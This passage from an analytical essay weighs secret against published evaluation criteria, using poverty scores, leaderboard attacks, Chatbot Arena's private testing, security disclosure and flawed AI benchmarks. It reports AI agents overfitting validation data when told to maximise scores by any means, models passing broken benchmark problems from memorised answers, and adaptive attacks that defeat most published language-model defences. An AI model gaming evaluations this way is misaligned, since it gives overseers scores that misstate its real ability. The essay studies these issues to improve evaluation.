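The difficulty of faking a measure explains much of the variation in gaming. The largest distortion came from clerks who could type in passing scores for a whole neighbourhood. At the other extreme, Indonesians would have had to live without televisions to game the measure, and they kept them. The size of the stake explains less. A few dollars were enough to change how Kenyans used their phones, while American cities, which had expensive regulations to avoid but could not easily fake cleaner air, reduced pollution by less than 2 per cent on the days that counted.

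We learn much less about disclosure from these cases. In Europe and Chicago, people already knew the rule, and the stakes rose. In the American study, the calendar and the penalties stayed the same, and Zou compared days that counted with days that didn't. Indonesia added questions and kept the weights secret. People learned the weights of a rule they had not known before only in Colombia and Kenya, and the researchers held the reward constant only in Kenya.

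The effects of disclosure and stakes on gaming multiply each other. In the scholarship model, the marks applicants gain by gaming are proportional to both the weight they think the test has and what a mark is worth to them. Suppose applicants who have to guess the weight think it is 0.2 when it is really 1, and the foundation then triples its awards.

| | Ordinary award | Triple award |
|---|---|---|
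| Applicants guess a weight of 0.2 | 0.2 marks | 0.6 marks |
| Applicants know the weight is 1 | 1 mark | 3 marks |

Gaming was fifteen times as common in the last of these situations as in the first, but disclosure alone multiplied it by only five, and the larger awards multiplied it by three. If the award had been worth nothing, publishing the weight would have made no difference. In Colombia, low scores were becoming more valuable while officials were learning to produce them, so no one can tell how much of the three million came from each cause.

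For the same reason, the Kenya results are of limited use to an evaluator whose decisions are worth far more than ten dollars. A family that stands to lose its health insurance will work harder to game a published formula than a phone user hoping for a small bonus, but it will also work harder to discover a secret one. Higher stakes could therefore widen or narrow the difference in gaming between hidden and disclosed rules, and the experiment tested its full formulas at only one level of reward.

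Based on these cases, I think disclosure's direct effect on gaming is well above zero for things people can change easily, and close to zero for things they would have to give up.

### An experiment that would settle it

A government about to replace its poverty score could find out much more by dividing 600 municipalities at random into three groups of 200. In the first, nobody outside the capital would know the weights and the cut-off. In the second, only local officials would know them, as in Colombia. In the third, the government would publish them and give each family its own score sheet. Within each group, half the municipalities would offer the usual benefit and half would offer one twice as large. Within each half, local staff would enter the answers in some municipalities, and visiting surveyors with no local ties would enter them in the others.

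To find out how much of the money goes to the wrong people, the government would also need a measure of living standards that nobody has a reason to falsify. A separate team could record what a sample of families in each municipality eats and spends, without knowing which group the municipality is in or passing the results to the benefits office. Counting families just below the cut-off would not be enough, because the count would miss the Colombian municipality that gave 45,000 people a score of 31, and a jump in numbers at the cut-off doesn't show whether those families were poor.

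Suppose that share varies between municipalities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A comparison of two groups of 200 then has a standard error of

10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1 percentage point,

so the experiment would usually detect a difference of about 3 points between secrecy and publication. To find out whether publication does more harm when the benefit is larger, the government would have to compare four groups of 100. The standard error would double to 2 points, and it could reliably detect only a difference of about 6.

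It would be especially useful to compare cases where only the officials know the formula with cases where the public knows it too. Publication might make families hide more refrigerators but also let neighbours and journalists catch dishonest clerks. These two effects could cancel out, and no existing study has measured both. Using the visiting surveyors would show how much of the gaming depends on local control of the records.

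The hardest part would be keeping the formula from the secret group, because officials in neighbouring municipalities talk to each other and a pamphlet is easy to copy. The government could assign 60 districts of ten municipalities each instead of single municipalities, but results within a district would probably be similar, so the standard errors would be larger. The government should also regularly ask officials and families in the secret group what they think the formula is.

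## How long does a hidden criterion stay hidden?

The proposed experiment would have to keep a formula secret for a year or two, but an evaluator that relies on secrecy has to keep its rule secret for as long as it uses it. The rule can get out even if nobody leaks it, because every verdict reveals something about it. Borrowers who compare notes can learn much of the rule, as in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations. A subject that can ask for a new verdict at any time learns faster.

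### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose a contestant takes a true-or-false test with 4,000 questions and may submit as many answer sheets as they like, but learns only their total score each time. They change one answer and resubmit the sheet. If the score rises by one, the new answer is right, and if it falls by one, the old answer was right. By repeating this for each question, they can learn every answer in 4,001 submissions without reading any of the questions.

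The organiser can largely stop this by rounding scores to the nearest per cent, because one answer is worth only a fortieth of a point. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that still works. The contestant submits k sheets filled in at random, keeps those that score above half, and then answers each question on a final sheet by majority vote among the kept sheets. Each kept sheet scored above half by luck, but it agrees with the answer key slightly more often than not, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that k submissions on n questions can inflate a score by an amount of order √(k/n).

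Under a normal approximation, the gain from this attack is about 0.22 × √(k/n) when k is well below n. This formula gives the following scores for 4,000 questions.

| Sheets handed in | Final score on these 4,000 questions | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52% | 50% |
| 250 | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attack badly inflated the contestant's leaderboard score, but the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to a half. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, protects its prizes by deciding the final ranking on answers that never counted towards the public leaderboard. It also limits how often a team may submit. But the public leaderboard can still mislead people during the competition.

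Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70, a sheet that scores 70.6 gets the reply "70", and a sheet that scores 72.2 gets "72". A score can rise by a whole point at most about a hundred times, so the contestant sees few new numbers however many sheets it hands in. The error of the reported best score is then at most of order

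(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

On 4,000 questions, going from 10 sheets to 1,000 raises this limit by about 13%, but it multiplies the gain from the attack on ordinary scores by ten.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the replay suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The protection weakens if one contestant opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

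### Why some old tests still rank models correctly

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two test sets that researchers had been tuning image classifiers against for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling the pictures as closely as they could. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new pictures, because their designers had the most feedback from the old ones.

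When Recht and colleagues tested models on new pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while an older one fell from 93.5 to 85.2. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures. Their comparison can't rule out that the old scores were inflated by the same amount for every model, but that would not affect the ranking.

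Later work mostly agrees. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite Roelofs and colleagues, who studied over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards. In Bertran, Roth and Wu's own experiments, AI agents spent up to several hundred rounds improving models against the same validation data, and scores on untouched data rose along with the validation scores. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best, so they seem to have made little use of the exact scores.

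In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate by test score, usually picking the best of 30 combinations. On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the runs ended with the same settings they would have had if tuned on separate validation data. Tuning on the test set did produce a gain, but it was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, though a model tuned that way had an advantage over one that was not.

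Blum and Hardt's explanation for these results, one of several possible, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements behave as if the Ladder were already in place. This may not hold for leaderboards that report many separate scores, because a new entry can be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of test questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k.

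Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks that had five to ten criteria each. Each attacking entry sent every question at random to one of two existing models, and the final entry combined the more successful of these random rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, its final entry came first on the reused questions, but not on held-out ones, in 95 per cent of trials on average. When it saw only new record totals, this happened in 48 per cent of trials. The attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. They leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

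A determined contestant can extract a hidden test from its scores, but most researchers who reused the old image tests apparently did not. They were looking for better classifiers. A prize or a product launch may attract people with other goals.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. Tomorrow's questions can't leak because nobody has written them yet, but the companies whose models take part can find out in private what visitors like.

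Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests and sampled the site from January to March 2025. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

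Choosing the best of many variants raises a score partly through luck. If each rating has a random error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will look about 20 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

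LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings of the identical model were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower rating benefits from the error. LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after release. If a rating based on 3,000 votes is 20 points too high, another 27,000 votes after release shrink the excess to about 2 points. LMArena estimates that the boost is around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls towards zero as new votes arrive.

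The paper's own simulations do little to settle the size of the gain. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on it, as the paper acknowledges.

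More votes will not remove the other part of the gain, because a company with 27 variants can keep the one whose style visitors prefer, and they will go on preferring it. LMArena sees this as helping providers find their best model. Choosing a variant this way would be an improvement if votes measured what people need from a model, but it is gaming to the extent that votes reward something else, such as a friendly tone. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also complained that LMArena's first response to the paper did not address picking the best of dozens of private variants.

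Taking part also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent. When Cohere raised its number of variants from one to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January.

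To test how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. On a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons with a rival, and the version with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the 70 per cent version scored slightly lower than the version with no Arena data (65.9 per cent against 66.5). LMArena points out that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it does not measure a gain on the live site. The results do suggest that what the model learned was specific to prompts of that kind.

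LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Larger laboratories submit more variants because they develop more. But a company that can afford to build only one model still gets less access under the same policy.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Under the policy it updated in April 2026, a provider must confirm in writing that the model it tested early is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These changes deal with lucky ratings and switched models, but the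 rules still let providers test several variants, see the results in private, and choose the one that voters like best.

### Google's leaked documentation

A leak can reveal in a day a criterion that the people it is applied to might have needed years to work out. Google ranks web pages by a rule that it describes only in general terms, and website owners pay consultants to guess the rest. Around 13 March 2024, an automated tool at Google placed internal documentation for the company's search system in a public code repository. Google tried to correct the mistake on 7 May, according to Tech Newsday's *Google's search secrets are accidentally leaked* (2024), but consultants already had copies and were soon discussing them in public.

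The documents covered more than 2,500 modules. They named the variables that Google stores but did not include the ranking algorithms, and ProMarket compares them to a list of ingredients without the recipe. Website owners learned many of the possible features but none of the weights, and they couldn't be sure that Google used every feature on the list. Rappler reports that the documents also suggested that Google collects data on clicks and from its Chrome browser and may use it, although company representatives had said that such data does not contribute to rankings.

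Google took more than 32 hours to confirm the documents were genuine, and it refused to discuss any particular signal, according to Search Engine Roundtable. It warned against drawing conclusions from out-of-context, outdated or incomplete information, and said it was working to protect its results from manipulation. It told Search Engine Land that individual signals keep changing but its core principles do not. If so, part of the leaked list will be out of date by now. Google can change its signals more freely than a benefits agency can change its weights.

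None of this coverage measures whether websites gamed the rankings more after the leak. This would be hard to measure because, as in Colombia, there is no comparison group without the information, and Google may have adjusted its signals in response. The leak is good evidence that a rich company with strong reasons for secrecy can lose part of a secret by accident, but it doesn't show how much harm follows.

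How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance per year of passing it on, independently of the others. With 20 people, the secret has an 82 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 37 per cent chance of lasting five. With 200 people, it has a 13 per cent chance of lasting one year. At that rate, a poverty score that hundreds of municipal clerks have to apply would probably leak within a year, even though each clerk is fairly discreet.

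### Who learns the rule first

The people being measured rarely discover a hidden criterion at the same time. Large companies can pay for more attempts, consultants can pool the experience of many clients, and people with connections can ask an official. On the 4,000-question test, a contestant who makes 1,000 submissions gains about 11 points, while one who makes 40 gains about 2. That nine-point difference has nothing to do with ability. If both had made 1,000 submissions, their scores would be equally inflated and their ranking would be correct.

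We can use the scholarship model to calculate how much this unevenness hurts the evaluator. Suppose the foundation hides the weight it gives the test. Most applicants think the test doesn't count, but some have heard that it does and prepare as if its weight were 1. The foundation knows how many have heard but not which ones, and it chooses the best weight it can.

| Share of applicants who have heard | Foundation's error |
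|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.50 |

The published weight of 0.59 gave an error of 0.29, so publishing becomes the better choice once about 9 per cent of applicants have heard about the hidden criterion. Once more than a quarter have heard, the foundation's judgments are less accurate than they would be if everybody knew. The applicants who have not heard lose most, because the foundation gives the larger awards to people who were only better informed.

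### Checking whether a secret still holds

A hidden criterion may have leaked even if the evaluator knows of no leak. To check, the evaluator can write a new test in the same way as the old one and give both to the same subjects. If scores fall across the board on the new test, its questions may just be harder, as with Recht and colleagues' pictures. A larger fall among subjects who had made more submissions or had better contacts would be much stronger evidence that they had learned the old test.

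Bertran and colleagues suggest another check for AI developers to use. One agent develops a model, and a second tries to rebuild it from the training data and a very short description, without seeing the validation data. In ordinary runs, the rebuilt model came close to the original's performance at 38 of 41 checkpoints with descriptions of only 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score by any means. Of the 102 resulting checkpoints, 38 were overfitted. The rebuilt model fell short of the original at all 38, even with descriptions of 128 tokens, and at only 6 of the other 64. The method has not yet been tested against a developer who overfits more subtly and tries to hide it.

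When the subjects are people, the evaluator can track whether they change in the direction the criterion rewards. The Kenyan participants' changes went in the rewarded direction about twice as often when they could see the formula. If a lender kept its formula secret and the share of changes in the rewarded direction rose from year to year, it would have reason to think that borrowers were learning the formula.

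The benefits agency could also test whether its secret cut-off has leaked by changing it. Suppose it has never published its cut-off of 40 and many households score 38 or 39. It lowers the cut-off to 37 in a random selection of districts and tells only the staff who need to know. If scores there begin to cluster at 35 and 36, someone is passing on the new number. If they stay at 38 and 39, people are probably still relying on the old number, which means it leaked at least once.

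## Does publication expose flaws faster than it helps those who exploit them?

A leak does more harm if the criterion contains flaws that the evaluator has never found. A flaw may be an easy way to game the score or a mistake, such as a wrong answer in a marking key. Supporters of publication hope that honest readers will find and report the flaws, while opponents expect the first people who find them to keep quiet and profit. Computer-security researchers have long had the same argument about publishing a program's source code, because both defenders and attackers can read it.

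### Why openness might make no difference

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, concluded that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He set out the assumptions behind this result more fully in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

He starts from the way large programs become more reliable with testing. Each bug has a rate, which is roughly the chance that an hour of random testing will reveal it. After t hours, testers have probably removed the bugs with rates well above 1/t, while bugs with rates far below 1/t seldom cause a failure. Most of the remaining danger comes from bugs with rates near 1/t. If the number of bugs with a rate close to ε is proportional to 1/ε, as Anderson derives for well-tested programs, the expected number of failures per hour is

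∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

Here e^(−εt) is the probability that a bug remains undetected after t hours of testing, and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug five times harder to find, the top of the estimate of three to five times that Anderson cites for mature programs. With K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, there are four possibilities.

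| Testers see the code | Attackers see the code | Average time an attacker needs to find a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | 10,000 hours |
| Yes | No | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | 2,000 hours |

When nobody can see the code, 10,000 hours of testing are only as useful as 2,000 hours with it. But attackers are also five times slower, so the two effects cancel out.

A company might hope to gain 50,000 hours of testing by showing the code only to its own staff. Anderson replies that outside testing soon exceeds the work of a few insiders. Even if hiding the code made bugs 100 times harder to find, fifty employees working 1,000 hours each would match only five million hours of outside testing, while 20,000 customers using the program for 1,000 hours each would supply twenty million. A benefits agency with a secret score doesn't have thousands of outsiders testing it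 in good faith. Its staff could keep their advantage over the people it scores, but a few people won't find many flaws.

The last row of the table describes a leak. Testers worked without the code, and then the attackers got hold of it.

### How long a repair takes

Anderson's result requires many independent bugs, which people find at random and repair immediately. Repairs are rarely that quick. He says IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Another company had nine months' notice before his team published a flaw, and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

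An example with invented numbers shows how repair time affects the tie between secrecy and publication. Suppose the subjects of a secret criterion discover a new flaw every five years, and the evaluator notices each one a year after they do. Publication makes both five times faster, so subjects find a flaw every year and the evaluator notices it 0.2 years later. In both cases, the evaluator takes another R years to repair each flaw. The average number of flaws open to gaming at any time is (1 + R)/5 under secrecy and 0.2 + R under publication.

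| Time to repair a flaw | Open flaws, secret rule | Open flaws, published rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 months | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The two policies do equally well when repairs are instant, as Anderson says they should. Publication does worse when repairs are slower, because it speeds up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

The table applies to a rule whose flaws never run out. If the rule had only ten and each repair took six months, publication would expose them all in ten years and allow 0.7 years of gaming per flaw, or 7 years in total. Secrecy would spread the discoveries over fifty years and allow 15 years of gaming. An evaluator who planned to replace the rule after ten years would still do better with secrecy, which would allow only about 3 years of gaming in that time. An evaluator can avoid much of the gaming that follows publication by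 publishing a draft before anything depends on it, although a subject who finds a valuable flaw in the draft may save it for later.

Researchers disagree about whether software flaws ever run out. Anderson discusses work by Eric Rescorla, who found that the supply was shrinking very slowly, if at all. Rescorla argued that disclosing a flaw might therefore do more harm than good, because the repaired program is hardly safer than before, while unrepaired copies become trivial to attack.

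A large number of rare flaws also favours the attacker, even in an open system. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand. A bank stress test with hundreds of equations is more exposed to this problem than a poverty score with twenty questions.

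Other departures from the ideal favor openness. Programmers may write better code if they know that strangers will read it, which lowers K. Anderson has seen many companies keep quiet about bugs and repair them only after bad publicity, so the threat of disclosure can shorten the repair delays that make disclosure harmful.

### What attackers learn from each attempt

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, asks in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) why soldiers hide their defences while many computer experts publish theirs. He gives the example of a pit covered by leaves, which may stop the first trespasser but won't stop a second who has heard about it.

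Suppose a trespasser has to cross four rows of ground, each with ten paths, nine of which end in hidden pits. Someone who doesn't know where the pits are has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting through. If each trespasser who falls in can warn the next, nine failures are enough to reveal each row's safe path, so the thirty-seventh trespasser at the latest will get through. The owner could restore the original odds by moving the pits to random places every night. Swire recommends this kind of random change because it stops attackers from using what they learned in earlier attempts.

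In the pit example, adding a fifth row makes success ten times less likely for trespassers who learn nothing, but delays those who share their experience by at most nine attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models AI attackers who vary their attempts or learn from them, and finds that small improvements in defences can make up for very large increases in the scale of attack. An extra row has this effect only if trespassers cannot pass on what they learn.

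Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which a trespasser can walk past many times without noticing it. Some checks on gaming work like the camera. Camacho and Conover searched Colombian records for near-identical interviews, and a family could not have detected such a search from its verdict. An evaluator can keep a check like that secret for much longer than a pass mark.

Swire's 2004 article on disclosure, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, says openness works best when it tells attackers little they don't already know, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them. The third condition depends on who must make the repair. An army can order a change at every base without telling the enemy, but the maker of a popular program may only be able to reach all its users in public.

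By this reasoning, a national benefits agency is more like the army, since it runs one scoring program and can correct it centrally. AI benchmarks are more like the popular program. Hundreds of developers and readers rely on the scores, and someone has to tell them when a test is wrong.

Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises Swire's article but notes that it rates each factor only as high or low. This is a limitation when the factors conflict, as they do for a benchmark whose developers learn from every attempt and also need to hear about every repair. Another critic, Dave Aitel, objected to comparing computers with physical defences at all. Swire replied on the Full Disclosure mailing list that he was explaining why the two often differ, because attackers can try a computer's defences many times, learn from each attempt and talk to one another.

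### An open cipher and a secret one

In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invited proposals for a new standard cipher. It accepted fifteen designs and published all of them. Cryptographers from many countries, including entrants who stood to gain from finding flaws in rival designs, tried to break them and found serious weaknesses in several. NIST narrowed the list to five in 1999, and in 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. Nobody has since published a practical way to break the full cipher.

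MIFARE Classic is a chip for contactless cards that transport companies and building managers began using in the 1990s. Its makers kept the cipher secret. In 2007 and 2008, independent researchers reconstructed it from the chips and cards, and soon showed that it gave little protection. NXP, which sold the chip, asked a Dutch court to stop a university team from publishing its findings, and the court refused. By then, enormous numbers of cards used the cipher. Because the cipher was part of the hardware, operators could not repair it with a software update and had to replace cards.

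NIST's critics looked for flaws before anyone depended on the winner, while MIFARE's critics did so only after it had been in use for more than a decade. Secrecy had kept friendly experts from examining the design all that time, but it did not stop determined ones, as in the 2,000-hour row of Anderson's table. Anderson reports a similar history for the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Few outsiders paid attention to the design for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

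These cases don't isolate the effect of openness. MIFARE's designers needed a very cheap chip and gave it a short key, which would have been a weakness in a published cipher too. NIST had the attention of the world's best cryptographers, which most published designs never get. Some secret ciphers may also have lasted as well as AES without anyone reporting it. Still, NIST, unlike MIFARE's makers, had chosen a design that would stay secure if its details became known, as Kerckhoffs advised.

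### Defences that failed after publication

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, and small, deliberate changes to a picture can make it give the wrong label. Researchers have published many defences against such changes, usually with test results that look good. Independent evaluators then test these defences knowing exactly how they work.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from a single conference that were meant to make classifiers hard to fool. Seven relied on an effect that made the classifier hard to test by the usual methods without making it hard to fool. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen newer defences and got past all of them, although many of the designers had tried to anticipate an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

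Publication exposed these flaws quickly and did little harm, since few people were relying on the defences. One of the methods Athalye and colleagues tested, training the classifier on altered pictures, held up, and later researchers built on it. But publication did not fix defences in general. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have almost no failures. When the evaluators adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

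An institution that had adopted one of these defences in secret would have gone on believing the original test results. If it had published the defence, it would have learned that the defence was inadequate and that it had no adequate replacement.

### Errors in AI benchmarks

In 2026, reviewers found many mistakes in three benchmarks that AI developers used to report progress. Two contained programming problems that anyone could read. The third, FrontierMath, consists of difficult mathematics problems that its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, has mostly kept unpublished.

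| Benchmark | Who could see the problems | What the reviewers examined | Problems with serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | 138 of 500 problems | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Anyone | All 731 with a filter, then 286 in detail | 200 or 249, depending on the method |
| FrontierMath | Epoch, OpenAI and the contributors and reviewers | The whole set of 350 | 147 |

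The percentages are not directly comparable, because the reviewers used different definitions and chose what to examine in different ways.

#### The two programming tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug fix in an open-source program. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Automated tests that the model does not see determine whether it passes. OpenAI had three engineers check each problem before releasing the benchmark in August 2024.

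Eighteen months later, OpenAI re-examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these problems had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct answer using another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

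If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible, in at least one case using memorized details from the program's later release notes. Faulty problems therefore tend to favour models that were trained on the answers. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, all could reproduce details of at least some problems or solutions.

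OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents reviewed the flagged problems, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, classed 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public problems were broken.

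The best pass rate on those 731 problems had risen in eight months from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, or 587 problems. The engineers counted only 482 problems as sound, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of those passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 problems. To pass any of the others, the model must have guessed a requirement that the description left out, or already known it.

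Public access clearly helped Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve reviewed SWE-bench Pro's automatic graders before OpenAI published its audit, and found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it examined. A competitor has an interest in finding faults, as NIST's entrants did, but also in exaggerating them. Because the problems are public, others can check Datacurve's claims.

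A developer has the most reason to look for mistakes that lower its score. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model had failed them, so the audit could find many tests that rejected good answers but few that accepted bad ones. Barr expects the same bias when banks comment on the Federal Reserve's models.

#### The restricted mathematics test

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see those problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and that Epoch cannot show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. So few people could have noticed a mistake.

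Early checks suggested that FrontierMath had few errors. Epoch AI's second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Later, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems and assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. After people reviewed the results, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42 per cent. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals across the whole benchmark, which left 338 problems.

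Restricted access probably let some of these errors last longer, but it can't be the whole explanation, because errors in the two public benchmarks also lasted until 2026. Better tools may have mattered more than access. OpenAI says AI models now make it practical to inspect tests in a depth that used to be too expensive. Publication also doesn't guarantee careful readers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first sample problem Epoch published contained a meaningless formula, which apparently nobody had reported until the essay's author did. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was meaningless but not that it made the whole problem nonsense, and Epoch corrected it.

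Restricted access did help once Epoch had found the errors. Most developers still hadn't seen the problems, so Epoch could correct them and use them again. Correcting SWE-bench Verified would have repaired the tests but could not have removed the answers from models that had already learned them. Publishing a benchmark's grading program and a sample of its problems would expose many faults while keeping the other problems private.

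Some tests have no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems. Anyone can examine the conjectures, but a developer who studies them in advance has to do real mathematics to benefit. Lean cannot check whether someone translated a conjecture correctly, but public readers can catch that sort of mistake. Once someone publishes a solution to a conjecture, the test needs a new problem to replace that conjecture.

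### Whether the repair arrives in time

Publication helps most when someone can fix a flaw and deploy the fix before the evaluator next applies the criterion. NIST could discard a weak cipher before it became the standard. A benchmark's owner can correct a marking program and rescore every model within weeks. The operators of MIFARE systems, by contrast, had to wait for new cards.

Poverty scores are slow to repair too. In Colombia, the government's records showed families clustering just below 47 points from 1998, but the scheme continued until 2003. New weights or a new cut-off would have taken benefits away from some families, and the officials who controlled the interviews could have learned the new rule as they had learned the old one. A reader who publicly reported the problem would have helped the government, but would also have alerted other municipalities before it was fixed.

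Some gaps between proxy and goal never close. Owning a refrigerator will always be an imperfect sign of how well a family lives, however many points it carries. Swire makes a similar exception for computer security, where describing a remaining hole helps only the attackers if the defenders have already patched every hole they can. An evaluator facing such a gap may still have good reasons to publish, but publishing won't speed up its repair.

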